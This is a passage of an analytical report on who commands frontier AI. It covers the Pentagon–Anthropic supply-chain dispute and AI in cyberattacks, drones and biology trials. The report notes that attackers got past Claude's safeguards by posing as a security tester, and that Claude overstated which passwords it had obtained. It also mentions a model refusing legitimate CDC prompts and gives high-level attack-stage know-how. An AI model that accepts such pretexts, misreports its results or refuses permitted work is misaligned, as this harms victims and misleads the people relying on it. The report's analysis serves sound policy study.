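|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Contracts | In January 2026 the Pentagon required an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts | Use of a model, if the company accepts the terms |
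| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | The power to stop a sale |
| Testing before use | Mainly agreements with developers | The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations | Knowledge of what a model can do |
| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The Pentagon threatened to use it on Anthropic in February 2026 | Possibly a model without the company's restrictions |
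| Supply-chain exclusion | Two procurement laws, described below | The Pentagon used both on Anthropic in March 2026 | The power to cut a company out of military supply |

Export controls are the most established of these powers. The US government can decide which countries get the best chips, and Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for China, such as the H800 and the H20. But the controls don't give the government chips for its own data centres, and smuggling weakens them. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model the number of smuggled chips in its estimates for China.

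A warning from testing is useful only if officials can act on it. The legal basis for testing can also be fragile. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a firmer legal basis, since it lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

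Singh and Reuel add blunter options for a state, such as cutting a company off from the power grid or requiring it to use government-controlled data centres. Cutting the power would hurt the company immediately, but the government couldn't use a data centre without electricity either. To use a model, a government needs the weights, the chips, and people who know how to run them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

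The hardest test of these powers so far began as an argument over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed the agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

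In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping two, which covered autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

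Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would name it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the Pentagon would be labeling the company a danger in one case and treating it as essential in the other.

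Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

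The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, whose definition includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim about the first law and the two public orders. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after both public orders, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see,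 change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers had largely abandoned Michael's argument.

Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and buying from Anthropic, as MeriTalk points out, provided it ends the relationship lawfully. A week later, Michael posted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the second law was still in force.

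On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority reasoned that "manipulate" doesn't imply bad intent, so the risk can come from "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

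Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that under the majority's reading, any supplier willing to enforce its contract counts as a threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

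The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws are worded differently, but they also reflect different views of how far judges should trust the government on security. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies during a war. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference but examined whether its stated fears were real.

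The Pentagon has a stronger case than the memo suggests. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits, which no army would welcome in a crisis. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders can't plan around (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but not a reason to make a company that produced catering software for the army stop using Claude.

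On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes any American business to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

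The Pentagon didn't obtain Claude for the two prohibited uses. It never carried out its threat to compel supply, so no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act allows that. Anthropic kept its terms but says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A penalty like this may work mainly by deterring other companies from setting similar terms.

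Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce on the Pentagon's systems. Its leverage over the Pentagon came mostly from deciding whether to supply the next model. Refusals trained into a model, however, stay with it wherever it runs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered a milder case of this in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

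### Who gets the strongest models first

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before letting the defenders it had selected use the model, and later gave government partners access too.

White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had declared the model's maker a security risk, so part of the department was reportedly adopting a model from that same company. Lin saw this as evidence that the risk was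 not the real motive for the declaration. It also suggests that an intelligence agency will overlook a declared security risk to get a better hacking tool.

The British government also got an early look when AISI tested Mythos Preview and, later in 2026, leading US models without their safeguards.

Governments were therefore among the first to use or test these models, well before the public. For Mythos, however, Anthropic invited them, alongside private organisations it had also chosen. It paid for some of the work itself, at no cost to its national security customers. An open-weight release gives nobody this head start unless the developer shares the model privately beforehand.

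### Command in China

A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have much less room to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Officials can also put pressure on companies informally. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company Ma had founded, two days before it was due.

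Both governments punished a critic who ran a large technology company. Unlike the other company, Anthropic could sue, publish its account and win most of its claims before one judge, while continuing to sell to everyone outside the government's reach.

The Chinese state has firmer command over less computing power. If five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, everyone else, including all of China, shares the remaining 29%, though smuggled chips could raise China's true share a little. Beijing also has reasons to keep its companies strong, since it would have less to command if it drove away its best engineers. Singh and Reuel describe industrial policies, such as Made in China 2025, through which the state supports domestic firms.

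### When company power counts as state power

A company's computing power adds to a state's own when the government can get jobs run on it against the company's wishes. Being able to ban the company, fine it or cut off its electricity isn't enough.

The American government doesn't need to force companies to help with most tasks, because they want its business. It can reasonably expect to buy much of the industry's capacity for logistics, intelligence analysis or cyber defence. One company's refusal matters little as long as a rival with a comparable model will take the contract. If every leading developer refused the same task, the government would have to compel them, and its power to do so is untested. Its access to computing power for mass domestic surveillance would be in doubt only if the refusals spread beyond Anthropic.

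China's government can count on its companies for more kinds of work, including work they might find distasteful. Most other governments can count on very little. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. A European or African government that rents American chips to run an American model is a customer with a large budget. The supplier can refuse to serve it, and the US government can restrict what it buys. If there is a data centre on its soil, it could seize the building, but it would then have to keep the machines running without the owner's staff or spare parts.

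Time limits both Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic filed its cases on 9 March, and the courts still hadn't settled them by November. The best American open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier, so by then the Pentagon could probably have downloaded a model close to the Claude it had been arguing about in March. No supplier could have withheld that model, but the Pentagon would still have needed computers to run it on.

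## Who gains more from AI in cyberattacks

Hacking is one of the few kinds of work in which someone with a few hundred dollars of computing power can threaten an organisation with thousands of staff. But breaking into a network is only part of an attack. AI has made some of the other parts cheap too, but attackers with more people, money and patience still have an advantage in the rest.

### Five stages of an attack

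An attacker first finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or an exposed password. The attacker then turns it into a reliable method of attack (an exploit), enters the network, moves from the first computer to the ones that matter, and finally makes money or gathers intelligence.

| Stage | What AI has made cheap | What still favours organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Searching large amounts of code | Enough computing power to find the rarest flaws |
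| Making it usable | Writing exploits for many known flaws | Exploits for new flaws and well-protected software |
| Entering | Trying known flaws and weak passwords on many targets | Planting insiders, or saving a secret flaw for one target |
| Moving through the network | Taking over networks that nobody is watching | Staying hidden |
| Profiting or spying | Sorting stolen files and writing ransom notes | Laundering large sums, and knowing which secrets matter |

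The first stage has changed most visibly. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed over 1,000 in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). AI has also found flaws in internet-connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

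Progress at the second stage depends on how new the flaw is. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of making flaws usable. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how it handles new ones.

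*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored only 52% on evading detection. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same, at 51%. How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker's goal. A spy reading a ministry's email for years has to stay hidden the whole time, while a criminal locking a hospital's files may need only a few hours.

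### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the small, weakly defended network that AISI also used to test open-weight models. AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest one, which has stronger security and no planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months on this network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

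| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the network to go unbeaten for much longer.

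The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Without the error, the attacks would probably have taken longer and cost more.

The safeguards matter for now. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if open-weight models stay about six months behind, people could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-2027.

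The lack of defenders may be more realistic than it sounds. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent its own testers into two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained broad control of both networks, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial break-in, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that even important networks can lack effective monitoring.

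Real networks can also be easier to enter than Zero Energy. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. Most of the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Well-protected targets remain harder to attack. OpenAI gives a model its "Critical" rating if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. "Hardened" covers a wide range of defenses, and a company that follows good security practice is still easier to attack than an intelligence agency's most secret network.

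### Who has used AI in real attacks

In the best-documented early case, a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. The operators got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Claude mainly saved labour, since a state that could already hack these targets needed fewer people to do it.

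Lone attackers have gained more from AI than states have, though they started with less capability. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude helped with the break-ins, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

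In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and usually moved on when a network was better protected. AI let the attacker try far more targets, but did not enable them to break into harder ones.

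Google's analysts believe that another group of Russian speakers carried out the first attack in which AI handled every stage of the break-in without human help. The system, which the analysts named exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after an update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

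Google identified the operators' language from comments in their code but did not name a group or a state, so the case shows that somebody can automate a break-in but not whether individuals or governments gain more from it. People also had to build the system and decide to run it, so the automation didn't include planning the campaign.

The largest theft of 2026 depended much less on AI. In late October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. After investigating, Binance said the hackers had prepared for months, which included conducting fake job interviews and hijacking one of the exchange's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Few individuals could spend months on such a plan or launder billions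 of dollars afterwards.

### Signs of a wider rise

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers use each month. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has fixed it.

| Period | Exploited zero-days per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 on average |
| Earlier in 2026 | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 |

The August figure is striking but covers only one month. The counts don't show who used the flaws or whether AI found them, and better detection could have raised the total.

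In September, and again in early November, The Record reported that the rapid discovery of flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The reports may not conflict, because attackers could be switching to AI without launching many more attacks overall.

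Many of the new attacks use frameworks, which are programs that direct AI models through an attack. Developers originally built them for companies to test their own security. The NCSC attributes their low cost largely to cheap open models and to illegal resellers of access to closed ones. It found that attackers were using the frameworks on familiar weaknesses, and that the tools inside them gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Attackers gain speed, persistence and the ability to attack more targets. The frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

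Attackers reportedly used one of these frameworks, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October 2026. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so investigators can't identify the attacker from the tool alone.

There is less evidence about British and American government systems. The Record reported on 23 November that the FBI faced a second data breach involving its National Crime Information Center, a police database, but that doesn't establish that the intruders used AI. The National Security Agency's internal network also failed that month, but the Associated Press reported that the US government had no evidence of a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence blamed the agency's work to fix flaws that AI had found. In Britain, the NCSC's account of a rise across several sectors doesn't establish that AI helped anyone break into a particular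 ministry.

States were already very active before the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that, according to Horne, hostile states were linked to 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of the year, and were behind three-quarters of such attacks over the past year. States are more interested in infrastructure than most criminals are, so their share of attacks on shops or schools may be very different.

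### Whom the NCSC expects to gain

Since January 2024, the NCSC has published forecasts of who would benefit from AI. Its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much each type of attacker would improve by 2025. In the table below, 0 means no improvement and 4 means significant improvement.

| Activity | Most capable states | Other capable states, organised crime and firms selling to states | Novices |
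|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Making malware and exploits | Possibly 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving through a network | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extracting data | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The NCSC expected novices to gain the most from AI in researching and deceiving targets, but it thought the most capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Both can be true because novices start "from a low base", so they can improve by a larger proportion and still fall further behind in absolute terms.

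In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations in the near term, because they had the money, data and expertise. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial or open-source models. It also thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

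AI has already exceeded parts of these forecasts. The 2024 forecast was that AI would not help novices move through a network, but by December 2026 a model had done all of that work in a test for $168. The attack that Google described was fully automated, though breaking into websites with recently fixed flaws may not count as "advanced". Zero Energy is stronger evidence against the 2025 forecast, but it was a simulation with no defenders.

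The forecasts about states have been more accurate. The Chinese campaign and the Binance theft both came from organisations with specialist staff and long-term plans. Google has also found a group linked to China building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. The NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

### How attack and defence scale

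Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In its 2026 annual review, however, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own the networks and can monitor and change them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of attack and defence helps explain how both could be right at different times. An attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed or failed to fix. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have a chance p of finding any given flaw. If they search independently and the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can expect to find 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If the defender fixes only 60% of what it finds, the number is 100 × p × (1 − 0.6p).

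| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

In the middle column, better searching helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, then helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe this pattern. In the right-hand column, the attacker keeps its gains because about 40 flaws stay open however well the defender searches. Developers also keep writing code with new flaws, so a defender that has caught up can fall behind again.

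The example treats all flaws as equally hard to find, but defenders will usually find the easy ones first, and the rest may take a lot of computing power or rare skills to find. An individual with a downloaded model would then mostly rediscover flaws that the defender had already fixed, while an intelligence agency would have the resources to keep looking. Better defences could therefore stop attacks by individuals before they stop attacks by states.

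Cost could delay or prevent this later phase. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the best AI may become too expensive for defenders to use across all their networks. A bank might be able to afford the best protection, but a small hospital probably couldn't.

### The work of fixing flaws

Defenders' chances of reaching the favourable part of the curve depend heavily on how fast they install fixes. A fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, but a single working exploit would be enough to attack websites that hadn't installed the fix.

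AI can make a defender faster and still leave it worse off, if it saves attackers more time. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly fixed flaw and a company needed 45 days to install the fix, so the company was exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company's to 20, the company is exposed for 18 days.

Chismon gives two reasons why companies can't simply automate the rest of the job. An attacker's software can detect whether an exploit worked, but a defender often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad fix can shut down the company it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. The failure at the National Security Agency is an example of this danger at one of the world's best-resourced security organisations.

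Governments are investing in defensive AI despite these limits. After a four-week trial, British officials extended a government project called DROMOS to working government networks, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Britain has allocated £70 million to a centre that will search for flaws across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Individuals can't match programmes like these, but finding more flaws helps only if hospitals and councils have the staff to fix them.

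After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their networks to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure may be more realistic for an organisation that can't test a fix that quickly. An attacker on the internet can't directly reach a machine that isn't connected to it, even if the machine has an undiscovered flaw.

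### Who reports attacks, and who doesn't

Much of the public evidence comes from organisations that gain from publishing it. *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, that attackers were already using AI to move faster than modern defences could handle. Google also sells security services, but its detailed account of exploit_agent includes specifics that other researchers can check.

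AI companies mostly see only their own users. Anthropic could see the criminal who used Claude against 17 organisations, but not someone running an open-weight model on their own computer, so its reports probably miss many of the attackers who were most careful to avoid detection.

Secrecy affects the evidence about states even more. An intelligence agency that uses AI to break into a foreign ministry's network will try to hide it, and the ministry may never notice. Public cases therefore over-represent easily noticed attackers, who are more likely to be criminals using off-the-shelf tools. Individuals could appear to be catching up in a count of known incidents even while the most capable states are pulling further ahead.

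### Access and effect

Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, sums up the case that the gap is narrowing. Attackers' reach has grown, and one person can now attack hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries, as the attacker that Amazon described did. The gap in access has narrowed because many more people can carry out the technical steps of an attack.

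The gap in what attackers achieve has narrowed less. If all 17 victims of the criminal who used Claude had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. The Binance thieves took about 740 times as much. The ratio only illustrates the gap, since these are two selected cases from different years. But the difference came largely from the thieves' patience and organisation, which a better hacking model doesn't supply. Espionage also favours states, since a stolen diplomatic cable is worth more to a government that can act on it.

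By contrast, someone who wants to disrupt a hospital by locking its computers doesn't need analysts, and can do serious harm even if nobody pays the ransom. The harm depends more on the victim's defences than on the attacker's resources. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. It also says that basic security practices can prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen so far, so individuals' power to disrupt will depend heavily on how many organisations still neglect those practices.

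## Drones, biological weapons and physical force

Physical attacks don't spread as easily as cyberattacks. Someone who has a working attack program can copy it for free and use it on a computer on the other side of the world. A drone attacker has to buy or build each drone and get it within range, and someone who wants a biological weapon has to grow something living. AI can supply knowledge and some skill, but materials, practice and logistics still limit most individuals.

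### What AI adds to a drone

Mexican cartels adopted armed drones without needing much AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts only 5 drone attacks by the cartels in 2020. There were 107 the next year and 233 the year after that, and the first six months of 2023 alone brought 260. These counts end before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so they mainly reflect the spread of cheap drones.

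Many cheap attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone. The pilot needs a radio link, which a defender can jam. AI software can make the drone less dependent on that link by working out its location from stored images of the ground, recognising a target, and steering the last stretch without a pilot. It can also coordinate several drones.

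Suppose an attacker launches 20 drones and jamming stops 16 of them. If AI lets half of the jammed drones carry on, 12 arrive instead of 4, but the attacker still has to obtain 20 drones and explosives for all of them.

The best-documented uses of this technology are by states. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in on cargo trucks. According to The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, Ukraine had used photographs of a retired bomber in a museum to train the drones to recognise their targets. The drones flew autonomously at first, then human pilots took over.

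By 2025, Ukrainian units were also using software that lets one operator pick a target and leaves a group of drones to coordinate the strike. Kempkey and colleagues call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. They add that nobody has yet observed swarms in operation that choose and attack targets without human input. People still have to scout targets and arm and transport the drones.

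### How skills leave a war zone

Downloading a model doesn't teach anyone how to fly a drone under fire or get around a particular jammer. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people learn these skills in war zones, either by travelling there to fight or because a state trains and equips them as allies. In July 2025, Defense News reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Such training, if it happened, can't explain the rise in attacks in Mexico, which came earlier.

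Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian rebel group. According to the same reporting, this aid played only a modest role. HTS had been making its own drones since 2019. So far, such groups have received human skill rather than AI.

To assess the danger, Kempkey and colleagues use a simple model of catastrophic terrorism:

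expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success kills 50 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Training that raises the success rate to 20% doubles the toll to 200. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the toll reaches 400. The model is then applied to three kinds of change to see whether each would raise the number of attempts, the success rate or the deaths per success.

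| Change | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from war zones | Unlikely now or later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI helps plan attacks | A realistic possibility now, likely later | A realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI helps groups work together | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |

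These ratings express confidence that a term will rise but don't estimate by how much, so "highly likely" could describe a very small increase. The later ratings also assume that armed groups get sufficiently capable AI.

The historical evidence supports some link between war and terrorism. About 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, where attacks are five to six times deadlier than in peaceful countries. But countries in conflict also have more weapons and weaker policing, so the effect of skill can't be isolated from these figures. At most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home and joined a plot, although plots involving these returnees were more likely to kill.

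Trying to acquire materials can also expose a plot in a way that planning with a chatbot doesn't. In 2015, a French extremist went to Ukraine and asked a serviceman for rifles, rocket launchers and 125 kilograms of TNT. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested the buyer at the Polish border.

### Do cheap drones weaken the state's hold on territory?

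The New Atlantis argues that AI drones threaten the basis of the modern state. Governments of large countries could once assume that bases and power stations far from the border were fairly safe, because an invading army weakens as it advances. Distance doesn't protect these sites from drones in a container that a truck driver unknowingly carries inland. If small groups can strike anywhere, the state can no longer guarantee its people's safety, and it loses part of its claim to be the only legitimate user of force.

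The essay predicts different results in different countries. In fragile states, such as Yemen, whole regions could become "gray zones" that the government rules only in name. In Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia, governments have the means to adapt. They would monitor civilians' communications, harden their borders and use AI to police their own populations. The capability gap would then narrow in weak states and widen in strong ones.

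The essay's two main examples give limited support to its claims about small groups, because governments carried out both attacks. Ukraine struck the bombers, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, using drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before a bombing campaign. Israel had used AI to sift vast amounts of intelligence for targets. A militant cell could buy similar drones, but it would not have an intelligence service or an air force.

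States can also produce drones on a scale that small groups can't match. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed attack drone, reverse-engineered it, and by December 2025 had set up a squadron in the Middle East to use its own version, called LUCAS. Kempkey and colleagues note that analysts also fear Iran could copy captured American drones and pass improvements to the Houthis in Yemen or Hezbollah in Lebanon. Even then, the groups would depend on a state for their best weapons.

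States have a less clear advantage in defence. Jamming works against drones that need a radio link, but drones that navigate by camera force defenders to rely more on guns, interceptors and nets. A government can put these around an air base, but probably not around every electricity substation. If a country had 10,000 substations and protecting each one cost $1 million, protecting them all would cost $10 billion, and an attacker could still target a water plant.

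Defenders in Ukraine have used cheap drones and sensors to inflict heavy losses on massed armoured assaults, which suggests that these technologies help whoever already holds the ground. In most countries that is the government, but in parts of Yemen it is the Houthis, whom American airstrikes have failed to defeat. Drones could therefore protect an established insurgency without helping a new one seize territory. Fully autonomous ground forces would help a state more, since it could hold territory with fewer soldiers and depend less on their consent.

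### What novices can do in a laboratory

A biological weapon needs far less material than an air force, so expertise might matter more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published trial of AI help in a laboratory, found no clear increase in the number of beginners who finished the work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with some safety filters switched off.

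Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the result is consistent with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

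The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably gave beginners a modest benefit at most.

Smaller laboratory trials can't settle the matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies, including a ten-person pilot in which the AI group tended to do better and an eight-person Anthropic trial that found no benefit.

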